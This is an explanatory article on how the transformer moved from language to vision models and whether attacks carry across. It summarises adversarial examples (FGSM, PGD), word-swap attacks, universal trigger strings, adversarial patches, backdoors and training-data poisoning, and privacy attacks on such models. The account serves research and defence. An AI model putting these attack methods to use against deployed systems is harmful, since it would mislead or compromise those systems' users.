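# Transformers in language and vision: how the architecture crossed over, and whether attacks and defences cross with it

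## What a transformer is, and what it means to attack one

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a sequence of vectors and updates them layer by layer, with each position in the sequence drawing on the others. A team at Google introduced it in 2017 for translating text. Within a year or two it was the basis of the leading language models, and after 2020 it became a leading architecture for images as well. Over roughly the same period, researchers developed many attacks on neural networks, such as altered pictures that a classifier mislabels, added phrases that change a model's output, and training data containing hidden triggers. They usually found each attack on either text or image models first. Since both kinds of model now use much the same architecture, an attack or defence that works on one might also work on the other.

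### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was built to translate English into German and French. It begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries for English and German together). A learned table gives each token an embedding, which is a vector of 512 numbers in the standard 2017 model. The network then adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position, because otherwise it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. The same scheme works for images once they are divided into tokens, and the Vision Transformer of 2020 uses square patches of the image.

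Tokens exchange information through self-attention. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another token's key sets how much of that other token's value flows in. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

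QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row.

In an example with invented vectors and d_k = 4, the last word of the sentence "the cat slept" has the query (2, 0, 2, 0).

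| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |

The output for "slept" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2), or about (2.75, 0.58), most of which comes from "cat".

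Without the division by √d_k, "cat" would have received 0.87 of the weight, and the weights tend to become more concentrated as keys get longer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so typical scores grow in proportion to √d_k. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax towards all-or-nothing weights, where the gradients used for learning almost vanish. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives this as the reason for the scaling.

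In this example, an attacker could replace "the" with a token whose key is (2, 0, 2, 0). The new token's scaled score is 4, which raises its weight to 0.84 and lowers the weight of "cat" to 0.11, so most of what "slept" takes in now comes from the altered token. This is harder in a real model, because each layer runs several attention operations in parallel (eight "heads" in the 2017 model, each with its own matrices), and controlling one head rarely decides the output. Still, any token can influence any other in a single step.

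The layer adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector. It then passes the sum through a small two-layer network, the MLP, and adds that result too. Each token therefore has a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, which researchers call the residual stream. The MLP computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the vector back to 512 numbers. It processes each token separately with the same weights, so tokens mix only in attention. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, which keeps the numbers in a workable range as layers add to them. The 2017 model did this after each addition; many later ones do it before each attention or MLP step.

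Two families of text model adopted the design in 2018, and they differ mainly in which tokens each token can draw on. In OpenAI's GPT, a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero, so "cat" could draw on "the" but never on "slept". OpenAI trained GPT to predict the next token, which also lets it generate text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, removed the restriction, so every token draws on the whole sentence. This makes next-word prediction useless as a training task, because each token can already draw on the next word. They instead picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those behind a placeholder, and trained the model to recover the originals. They describe BERT and GPT as "nearly identical" in architecture apart from the masking, and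 the BERT they built to GPT's size averaged 79.6 on a standard set of language tasks, against GPT's 75.1. The training task also changed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the mask alone. An attacker who adds a phrase to the end of a text can change every token's vector in BERT, whereas in GPT the earlier tokens' vectors stay the same.

Before transformers, most image models were convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN slides small filters over the picture. A filter might be a 3 × 3 grid of weights; at each position the network multiplies the pixels underneath by those weights and adds up the results. The sum is large where the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge, is present. Each later layer applies filters to the maps produced by the one before, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant pixels. With 3 × 3 filters, a value in the first layer depends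 on a region three pixels wide, in the second layer five, and in the tenth twenty-one, though CNNs used in practice widen the region faster by shrinking the maps between some layers. Vaswani and colleagues contrasted this with self-attention, which links all positions in one layer but needs computation that grows with the square of their number. CNNs also have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together, which a transformer mostly has to learn from data.

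### Ways of attacking a model

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an input deliberately altered to make a model err. They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a CNN, labelled a series of the altered images "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

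That search is slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) replaced it with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the loss, which training minimizes, and its gradient with respect to the image shows which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known result, in which a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which has become the standard test, repeats the step many times in small increments and brings the image back within the permitted change whenever it goes over.

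An attacker can't make this kind of small change to text, because no word lies 0.0065 of the way from "good" to "bad", and has to swap whole tokens instead. *In Transformer We Trust* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, describes one such method, TextFooler, which finds the words that matter most to a classifier's decision and replaces them with near-synonyms until the label changes.

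In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may change only one small region of the image but may change it in any way, so the patch can be plainly visible and can be printed as a sticker. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar, home-made example. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, classified an apple with the word "iPod" stuck to it as an iPod.

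All of these attacks change only the model's input, whereas a backdoor changes the model itself, usually through poisoned training data. The model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a rare word or a small coloured square, and then it behaves as the attacker intended. Poisoning can require very little data. Bommasani and colleagues cite a targeted attack on CLIP-style models that required changing as few as two of 3 million training examples. Other attacks try to recover private training data. A model may have memorised passages of its training text and may reproduce them when prompted skilfully. When several parties train a model together, an eavesdropper may be able to reconstruct their examples from the updates they exchange.

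The current edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, sorts the most widely studied attacks in the same way, into evasion (adversarial inputs, including patches), poisoning and privacy attacks. The attacker's access matters as much as the type of attack. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, including the gradients that PGD needs, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. This rate means little unless the reader knows what access the attacker had.

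### Three meanings of "carrying over"

People say that an attack "carries over" when they mean quite different things, and the evidence for one meaning can be worthless for another.

In the narrowest sense, an attack crosses over when an input made to fool one model also fools another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured it on small classifiers of handwritten digits. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise fooled that smaller network 0% of the time. Examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time, and a classifier of a different type was fooled 2 to 3% of the time. Transfer therefore varies between models and can be stronger in one direction than the other. Black-box attackers can use it by crafting an input on their own model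 and trying it on the target. Transfer between text and vision mostly makes no sense, because a language model cannot read a photograph. It becomes possible where a system accepts both kinds of input, or where two systems contain the same image encoder.

Porting means adapting a method from one domain and running it afresh in the other. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one fixed, barely visible pattern, added to almost any natural photograph, made image classifiers err with high probability. The text version, from 2019, is a fixed string of words that causes errors whatever text it accompanies. Mondal and Jagtap report that the string "zoning tapping fiennes" and others like it cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 85% to below 30%. This ported the idea rather than any particular pixel pattern, and the search had to change because it now had to choose among whole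 words. A successful port shows that both models are open to that sort of search, though they may fail for different reasons.

The same weakness can also appear in both domains without anyone having carried it from one to the other. Bommasani and colleagues note that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, learned to use green grass as a sign of a cow. Reading-comprehension models seem to rely on similar shortcuts. Mondal and Jagtap report that when researchers added irrelevant sentences that shared keywords with the question, the average F1 score, which measures how well the answers overlap with the correct ones, fell from 75% to 36%. It fell to 7% when they added ungrammatical strings of words. In both cases the model had learned a simple cue that usually worked. Such parallels are the most interesting for a theory of shared flaws, but also the easiest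 to over-read, because failures that look alike can have largely different causes.

### Shared designs and shared flaws

Bommasani and colleagues gave the fullest statement of homogenization, the worry that common machinery spreads common defects. They study foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. In their account, machine learning first led many applications to share a learning algorithm, deep learning then led them to share an architecture, and foundation models led them to share the model itself. By 2021 almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT. Any improvement or defect in one of those models reaches every system built on it. Like an operating system, the base model is a single point of failure for security, because one poisoned dataset might compromise every application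 downstream.

They also argue that the same concentration could help defenders by serving as a "choke point" for attacks. An operating system is a good place to put defences because its maker can spend far more on security than the developer of any single application could. Similarly, a base model that resists adversarial examples can keep that resistance after others adapt it.

Most of this argument, for and against, is about shared weights. Bommasani and colleagues also discuss shared architecture, listing the similar transformers used for text, images, speech, proteins and molecules, but the implication they draw is that these fields may share a common set of tools. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) comes closer to a warning about architecture when it says that the standard recipe of transformers and backpropagation is "locking in the recipe", but its complaint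 is about standardisation in general. The claim that a text model and an image model will fail alike because both are transformers goes further. Two such models trained separately share the attention formula and the layout around it, but no weights and little or no data.

Shared datasets can also make systems more alike. The grass-and-cow shortcut spread because so many groups trained on ImageNet. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) therefore separates reliance on a few base models from reliance on a few datasets and on a few organisations. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested shared data and shared models in separate experiments to see whether systems end up failing the same individuals. It found that shared training data appears to make this worse.

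When text and image models show the same weakness, the cause could be the architecture, the data and training, or reused weights. If the cause is a part of the architecture, such as attention or the residual stream, a CNN trained on the same data in the same way should show the weakness much less, and transformers should show it whatever data they learned from. If the cause is the data or the training objective, as one well-known view of adversarial examples holds, the weakness should follow the dataset from one architecture to another. If the cause is reused weights, the weakness should disappear when the model is trained from scratch.

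In early work, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples also fooled networks trained from scratch on separate data, so reused weights can't explain the transfer in that case. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the problem to the architecture, arguing that networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear model, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which adds up over many thousands of pixels. But this explanation would apply to nearly every neural network, including CNNs, so it gives no reason to single out transformers.

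Mondal and Jagtap single out transformers, describing "recurring structural vulnerabilities" across domains and suggesting that universal triggers succeed because of the way transformers combine token embeddings. That may be right, but their paper is a review and contains no experiment that changes the architecture while holding the data fixed. They also describe the sixteen reading-comprehension models that were misled by irrelevant sentences as transformer-based. The study of those models came out in July 2017, a month after the transformer did, so the models were almost certainly older designs, and their failure is poor evidence about transformers in particular.

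## How the Vision Transformer of 2020 reads an image

### Too many pixels

Self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of tokens. A sentence of 50 tokens has 2,500 pairs, counting each token's pair with itself. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. With one token per pixel, that makes about 2.5 billion pairs, and every attention head in every layer computes a separate score for each pair. At four bytes per score, the scores for a single head would take up about 10 gigabytes.

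Researchers began looking for ways round this soon after the transformer appeared. In *Image Transformer*, Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues (2018) built a model that generates pictures one colour value at a time. Even a 32 × 32 picture has 3,072 such values, which they judged too many for full attention. They divided the picture into blocks and let each position draw only on its own block and some of the positions generated just before it. The model beat the best published score for modelling ImageNet pictures, but a position could no longer draw on the whole image in one step. *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey, lists this as a drawback of local attention. It is a serious one, because that reach was attention's main advantage over convolution.

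Another option was to let a CNN shrink the image first. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) did this in DETR, a system that draws labelled boxes around the objects in a picture. Its CNN reduces each side of the image 32-fold, so an 800 × 1,333 pixel photograph becomes a grid of roughly a thousand positions, and a transformer then compares them all with one another. Overall, DETR matched Faster R-CNN, a heavily tuned CNN detector, but it did better on large objects, probably because attention can relate distant parts of the image, and worse on small ones. Doubling the grid's resolution helped with small objects, but it quadrupled the number of positions, so self-attention in the encoder took 16 times as much computation.

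OpenAI's image GPT did not use a CNN. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues trained a model with the same design as the language model GPT-2 to predict each pixel from the ones before it, in reading order. They calculated that with full-size images not even one layer would fit on a GPU, so they shrank the images to between 32 and 64 pixels a side. They also reduced the palette to 512 colours, so that each pixel took one token instead of three. The largest model had 6.8 billion parameters. A simple linear classifier that took the model's internal vectors as input got 72.0% of ImageNet test images right. This measures what the model had learned without labels, so it isn't directly comparable with the accuracies below. According to OpenAI's *Image GPT*, a smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters took about 2,500 days of computing on a V100 GPU, against about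 70 for MoCo, which performed similarly.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) built the closest forerunner of the Vision Transformer in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*. They grouped pixels into 2 × 2 squares and applied full attention to the 256 squares of a 32 × 32 picture. They also proved that an attention layer can reproduce any convolution if it has one head for each cell of the filter. For a 3 × 3 filter, each of the nine heads attends only to the pixel at one fixed offset, such as one up and one to the left, and multiplies it by the filter weights for that cell. The sum of the nine results is the convolution.

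Cordonnier and colleagues' best model scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. A small ResNet, from the most widely used family of CNNs, scored the same. But the attention weights in their model depended only on the pixels' relative positions. When the weights also depended on the pixels' content, as they do in a text transformer, accuracy fell to 87.1%. They thought this version was harder to train because it had more parameters. Nobody had yet shown that the kind of attention used in text transformers could compete with CNNs on images of normal size.

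### From patches to a label

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, left attention unchanged and made the tokens bigger. Their Vision Transformer, or ViT, treats a square patch of the image the way a language model treats a word. They kept the standard transformer partly because it could reuse the fast code that already existed for text. Restricted forms of attention need less computation in theory but often run slowly on real chips. The group reimplemented one of them, a ResNet with attention along rows and columns in place of its 3 × 3 convolutions, and found it too slow on Google's hardware for large experiments.

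The model first cuts an image of H × W pixels into patches of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For a 224 × 224 image and 16 × 16 patches, N is 50,176/256 = 196, in a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, and the model writes these 768 numbers out as a single row. With x₁ to x_N for the rows, the input to the transformer is

z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; …; x_N E] + E_pos

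E is a learned matrix that turns each row into an embedding of length D. In the Base model D is also 768, so E has 768 × 768, or 589,824, weights, which all patches share. A language model looks up its embeddings in a table with a fixed number of entries, but ViT computes them from the pixels, so it can embed a patch that never occurred in training. A tiny change to the pixels also moves the embedding a tiny distance, so an attacker can use PGD on a ViT's pixels, as on a CNN's, without the word swaps that text requires.

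The first entry, x_class, is a learned vector that is the same for every image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues borrowed the idea from BERT and call the vector the class token. It brings the sequence to 197 tokens. As it passes through the layers, it collects information from the patches, and the model uses it at the end to compute its answer.

E_pos contains one learned vector for each of the 197 positions and does the same job as the position vectors in a text transformer.

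The sequence then goes through a standard transformer encoder. Layer ℓ performs two steps:

z′_ℓ = MSA(LN(z_{ℓ−1})) + z_{ℓ−1}

z_ℓ = MLP(LN(z′_ℓ)) + z′_ℓ

MSA is self-attention with several heads, LN is layer normalisation, and the term after each plus sign is the residual stream. As in BERT, every token can draw on every other. The MLP is 3,072 numbers wide in the Base model and uses a smooth curve called GELU in place of the 2017 model's max(0, x). After the last layer, L, the model keeps only the vector of the class token, in position 0:

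y = LN(z_L⁰)

A small classifier turns y into a score for each category.

With 197 tokens, each head has 197² = 38,809 pairs to score. The Base model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes about 5.6 million scores for an image, far fewer than the 2.5 billion that one head would need for single pixels. The saving is so large because the number of pairs depends on the fourth power of the patch width: halving the width gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs. For a 224 × 224 image the figures are:

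| Patch size in pixels | Tokens, with class token | Pairs per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 50,177 | about 2.5 billion |
| 2 × 2 | 12,545 | about 157 million |
| 14 × 14 | 257 | 66,049 |
| 16 × 16 | 197 | 38,809 |
| 32 × 32 | 50 | 2,500 |

The model cuts an image into 16-pixel squares without regard to what it shows, so a square can split an eye in half or contain nothing but sky. This size was a compromise that reduced computation but lost some accuracy. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, found that accuracy kept improving as they made the patches smaller, down to single pixels. They trained a Base-sized model on sequences of 50,176 tokens, a length that had been impractical five years earlier, and it scored 84.6% on ImageNet.

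Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how much the parts borrowed from text models mattered. Averaging the patch vectors worked as well as using a class token. Their first attempt at averaging had failed badly because the learning rate was unsuitable. The class token may even do some harm when it is present from the first layer, since Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, improved accuracy by adding it only towards the end of the network.

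Position mattered more, but its effect was still modest. In a quick test that fitted a linear classifier to five labelled images per category, the model scored 61.4% without position embeddings and 64.2% with the standard ones. Unordered patches therefore contain most of what the model needs to name the object. The standard scheme numbers the patches from 1 to 196 in reading order, so it doesn't specify that patch 15 is directly below patch 1. Separate row and column embeddings didn't help, however (64.0%), because the model had learned the grid in training. Neighbouring patches had developed similar position embeddings, as had patches in the same row or column. Position embeddings later became a privacy concern, because the updates a model sends during shared training can leak images through them.

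Dosovitskiy and colleagues also took two of their model sizes, Base and Large, from the text model BERT, and added a bigger one, Huge. Base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters. Large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 307 million parameters. Huge has 32 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 632 million parameters. In a name such as ViT-L/16, the L stands for Large and the 16 is the patch width in pixels.

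### What a CNN has built in and a ViT must learn

A network's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that its design makes before any training. Every convolutional layer in a CNN has two of these assumptions built in: nearby pixels belong together, and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The second is built in by using the same filters across the whole image. If a cat moves 50 pixels to the right, the response of a filter that detects ears moves with it, a property called translation equivariance.

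ViT has much less of this. Its MLPs do treat all positions alike, but its attention layers link the whole image from the start. ViT uses the two-dimensional layout only when cutting the image into patches and when adjusting to larger images. A 384 × 384 picture has 576 patches, so the model needs more position embeddings than it has learned, and the developers fill in the missing ones by interpolating across the grid. The model has to learn everything else about how patches relate in space from the training images.

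After training, some heads in the lowest layers drew mainly on nearby patches, much like a convolution, while others in the same layers drew on most of the image. This local attention was less pronounced when Dosovitskiy and colleagues put a ResNet in front of the transformer, which suggests that the local heads served a similar function to a CNN's early layers. Cordonnier and colleagues had found that first-layer heads in their small models also learned to attend to a grid of pixels around the one being updated. A transformer can therefore learn to behave partly like a CNN, but it needs examples to do so.

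The cost shows up in the amount of data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained the same models on three collections of labelled photographs and then fine-tuned them, meaning that they continued the training on ImageNet at a higher resolution. Accuracy on ImageNet was as follows:

| Pre-training data | Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97% | 85.15% |
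| JFT-300M (private to Google) | 303 million | 84.15% | 87.12% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. The Large model also did worse than the Base one, which suggests that it had fitted peculiarities of the training images. With bigger training sets, the ViTs caught up with the ResNets and then passed them, and the larger ViTs began to do better than the smaller ones.

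The three collections differ in their categories as well as their size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of quantity. A second experiment came closer by using random subsets of JFT-300M with the same training settings throughout. ViT-B/32 did much worse than ResNet50, a CNN that takes slightly more computing time, when both trained on 9 million images, but better when they trained on 90 million or more. Built-in assumptions seem to help a network when data are scarce and hold it back slightly when data are plentiful.

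### The results of 2020

The best model, ViT-H/14, reached 88.55% on ImageNet after pre-training on JFT-300M. It used patches of 14×14 pixels, rather than the 16×16 in the paper's title. The main comparison was with BiT-L, a very large ResNet that several of the same researchers had described in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019). BiT-L had reached 87.5% after pre-training on the same dataset. Pre-training took about 2,500 TPUv3-core-days for ViT-H/14 and 9,900 for BiT-L, where a core-day is one day's work by one core of Google's third-generation AI chip. The smaller ViT-L/16 also narrowly beat BiT-L, reaching 87.76% with 680 core-days of pre-training.

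The accuracy record was only a slight improvement, since Noisy Student, another CNN, had already reached 88.4 to 88.5%, though its training took 12,300 core-days. The saving in computation was the stronger result, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues cautioned that some of it might come from differences in training schedule and other settings. They therefore trained ResNets and ViTs of many sizes on JFT-300M and plotted accuracy against computation. ViTs needed two to four times less computation for the same accuracy, averaged over five datasets. This is a fairer estimate of what the architecture contributed than the fourfold and fourteenfold gaps with BiT-L. Hybrids with a ResNet in front did slightly better than plain ViTs when computation was limited, but the difference disappeared as computation increased.

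Pre-training without labels carried over from text less well. BERT and GPT had learned from raw text, whereas these ViTs learned from labelled images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried a version of BERT's training task in which the model predicted the average colour of corrupted patches. Pre-trained this way, ViT-B/16 reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points better than training from scratch but 4 points worse than pre-training with labels. A typical text transformer and a typical ViT in 2020 therefore had nearly the same architecture but quite different training. If they fail differently, the cause could be either the small differences in architecture or the differences in training.

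### Getting by with less data

Within months, *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) showed that a ViT does not need hundreds of millions of labelled images. Few groups outside Google could have trained one on that many. DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B, trained on ImageNet alone for 53 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. It scored 81.8%, or 83.1% after 20 more hours of fine-tuning at 384 × 384 pixels. The comparable ViT-B/16 had scored 77.9% at that resolution.

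Most of the recipe alters the training images so that the model rarely gets the same input twice. Touvron and colleagues applied random distortions, erased random rectangles, blended pairs of images together with their labels (Mixup), and pasted a piece of one image into another (CutMix). Each batch contained several differently altered copies of the same picture. The altered images teach the model some of what is built into a CNN, such as that a cat is still a cat when it is shifted or partly hidden. Touvron and colleagues also skipped some layers at random during training (stochastic depth), lowered the weight decay, which penalises large weights, and removed dropout, which switches off random units.

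They then removed ingredients one at a time. Without the repeated copies, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 76.5%, and without either way of mixing images it fell to 75.8%. Removing either random erasing or stochastic depth left accuracy below 5%, though they noted that other settings might have rescued the training. The recipe was clearly sensitive to such changes, but its success shows that much of ViT's deficit in 2020 came from how Google had trained it on ImageNet, since the architecture hadn't changed. Any comparison of ViTs and CNNs, including one of their resistance to attack, can go wrong in the same way if the two were trained differently.

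Touvron and colleagues gained more by using a CNN as a teacher. They added a second learned token, the distillation token, next to the class token and trained it to reproduce the label that the teacher gave each image, right or wrong. CNNs made better teachers than transformers, probably because the labels pass on some of the CNN's inductive bias. A student reached 81.9% accuracy with another DeiT-B as teacher (81.8%) and 82.7% with a CNN teacher of almost the same accuracy (81.7%). The predictions are consistent with this explanation. A DeiT trained without a teacher classified 13.3% of test images differently from the CNN, compared with 10.2% for one trained with a CNN teacher. With a stronger CNN teacher, longer training and higher resolution, DeiT-B reached 85.2%, above the 84.15% of the ViT-B/16 pre-trained on JFT-300M. Although a DeiT of this kind has no convolutional layers, part of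 what it learned came from a CNN, so it is not a clean example of a transformer.

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) measured the trade-off more systematically, using one codebase and the same test procedure for every model. Well-chosen augmentation and regularisation improved accuracy about as much as training on ten times as much data. With these methods, ViTs pre-trained on the public ImageNet-21k matched or beat earlier ones pre-trained on JFT-300M. Reaching a given accuracy with less data still took about the same amount of computation. On ImageNet-21k with a fixed training budget, augmentation made all but the largest models worse.

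About 3,000 pet photographs were too few to train a ViT from scratch to anywhere near the accuracy of a fine-tuned, pre-trained one, regardless of the amount of training. With about 30,000 satellite images, training from scratch could come close, but only with roughly a hundred times the computation and a long search for good settings. Steiner and colleagues therefore advised most users to download a pre-trained model, and they released more than 50,000 of their own. Developers who follow that advice also inherit any flaws in the downloaded weights.

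## What vision and language transformers share today

The ViT of 2020 had nearly the same layers as BERT but learned from labelled photographs. Google also tried training it on a version of BERT's task, but the results fell well short. Over the next five years, researchers brought more from language models into image models, first training methods and later newer internal parts. Many image models also became components of systems that process text.

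### Learning from images without labels

BERT learns by predicting hidden words. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, identified two obstacles to training on image patches the same way. A language model picks the missing word from a fixed vocabulary, but image patches have no such vocabulary. The model could predict pixels directly, but they expected this to waste its capacity on fine detail. They therefore gave images a vocabulary, using a tokenizer that OpenAI had released with its image generator DALL-E. The tokenizer is a separate network that divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid and assigns each cell one of 8,192 codes.

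BEiT replaces about 40% of the patches with a learned placeholder, and the ViT predicts the code for each missing patch. The visible patches enter the model as raw pixels, so the codes serve only as prediction targets. After this pre-training on ImageNet and fine-tuning with labels, the Base model reached 83.4% accuracy. DeiT-B, trained with a similar recipe but from labels alone, reached 81.8%.

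*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) went back to predicting pixels. Its method, MAE, removes 75% of the patches at random, and the encoder processes only the rest. Only 49 of 196 patches remain, so the encoder's attention scores one sixteenth as many pairs. A small decoder then rebuilds the missing pixels from the encoder's output and placeholders for the missing patches. MAE masks a much larger share of its input than BERT does because images are so redundant that a single missing patch can largely be inferred from its neighbours. The Base model scored 83.6%. Bao and colleagues had found pixel prediction clearly worse than predicting codes, so the much larger mask may be why it worked in MAE.

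GPT's task took longer to adapt. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners*, trained a ViT called NEPA to predict each patch's embedding from the patches before it, under the same kind of mask as GPT. If z is a patch's actual embedding, ẑ the predicted one and T the number of patches, the loss is

L = −(1/(T − 1)) · Σ cos(ẑ_{t+1}, z_{t+1})

where the sum runs over t from 1 to T − 1. A model could minimise this by giving every patch the same embedding, and training did collapse in that way unless the researchers stopped the gradient from flowing through the target z.

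NEPA's Base model reached 83.8% when Xu and colleagues removed the mask for fine-tuning, and 82.5% when they kept it. It used 14-pixel patches where BEiT used 16-pixel ones, so its small lead over BEiT and MAE doesn't show that its objective is better. Without fine-tuning, a simple classifier that averaged the model's output vectors scored only 14.1%. GPT's objective can therefore train an image model, but the finished classifier works better when every patch can draw on the whole picture.

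### Attention in windows

*Swin Transformer* (2021) restored some of the locality that ViT had given up. The paper argued that images differ from text in two ways that matter for attention: objects vary greatly in size, and a picture has far more pixels than a passage has words. Swin divides the patches into non-overlapping windows and computes attention only within each window. The next layer shifts the windows by a few patches so that information can pass across the old boundaries. Between stages, the model merges neighbouring patches, so later layers work on a coarser grid, as in a CNN.

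An image of 3,136 patches has about 9.8 million pairs of patches under full attention. If the model divides the image into 64 windows of 49 patches and applies attention only within each window, about 154,000 pairs remain. With windows of the same size, doubling the image's height and width quadruples the number of pairs, a relationship that *Vision Transformer* (2022), a short review, describes in more general terms. Under full attention, the number would increase 16-fold.

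Swin beat the previous best result on COCO, a standard test of object detection, by 2.7 points. It uses the same attention formula as ViT but, like a CNN, it also assumes that nearby pixels are related, so a finding about "vision transformers" may hold for only one of them. But most leading general-purpose image encoders still use the plain ViT.

### Encoders trained with captions, and without

CLIP, the OpenAI model that took an apple for an iPod, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a single vector, and training pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together. For a batch of N pairs, with s_ij for the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

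L_i = −log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) )

where τ is a learned constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the other N − 1. A matching term does the same for each caption. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs, according to *iDocV2* (2026). To classify a picture, a user can embed a phrase for each category and pick the closest, so the categories need not be fixed in advance.

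*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor, which replaces this competition among captions with a yes-or-no judgement of whether each image and caption in a batch match. A batch of 32,000 pairs gives about a billion combinations, of which 32,000 match. The image encoder is a standard ViT with learned position embeddings, and the text encoder has the same architecture except in the largest version. The image encoder takes 16-pixel patches, and the text encoder takes tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000. For the last fifth of training, Tschannen and colleagues added a masked-patch task and a second task in which the model sees part of an image and has to match its own representation of the whole image.

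Those two additions came from Meta's DINO family of models, which learn without captions. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a ViT with 6.7 billion parameters on a collection including 1.7 billion images selected from public Instagram posts. A "student" network receives crops and partly masked images and learns to match the output of a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's. For a hidden patch, the student predicts the teacher's vector, whereas BEiT predicts a code and MAE predicts the pixels.

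DINOv3 uses several parts common in language models, including rotary position embeddings and a gated MLP. Siméoni and colleagues also used the large model to train smaller ViTs and some ConvNeXts, which are CNNs. Training CNNs from a transformer reverses the approach of DeiT, a transformer that learned from a CNN in 2020. If one of these ConvNeXts fails in the same way as one of the smaller ViTs, the cause could be their shared teacher.

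Newer encoders have mostly combined these methods. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a ViT alongside a standard text transformer, using both CLIP's loss and DINO-style losses. In a comparison at the Large size, it beat DINOv3 on four of six measures. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) trained smaller encoders on DINOv3's own dataset. In November 2026, *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* still named DINOv3 as the most recent major vision model, and *PoseBench* (2026) described the field as ViTs that differ in their training objective.

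### Joining the image encoder to a language model

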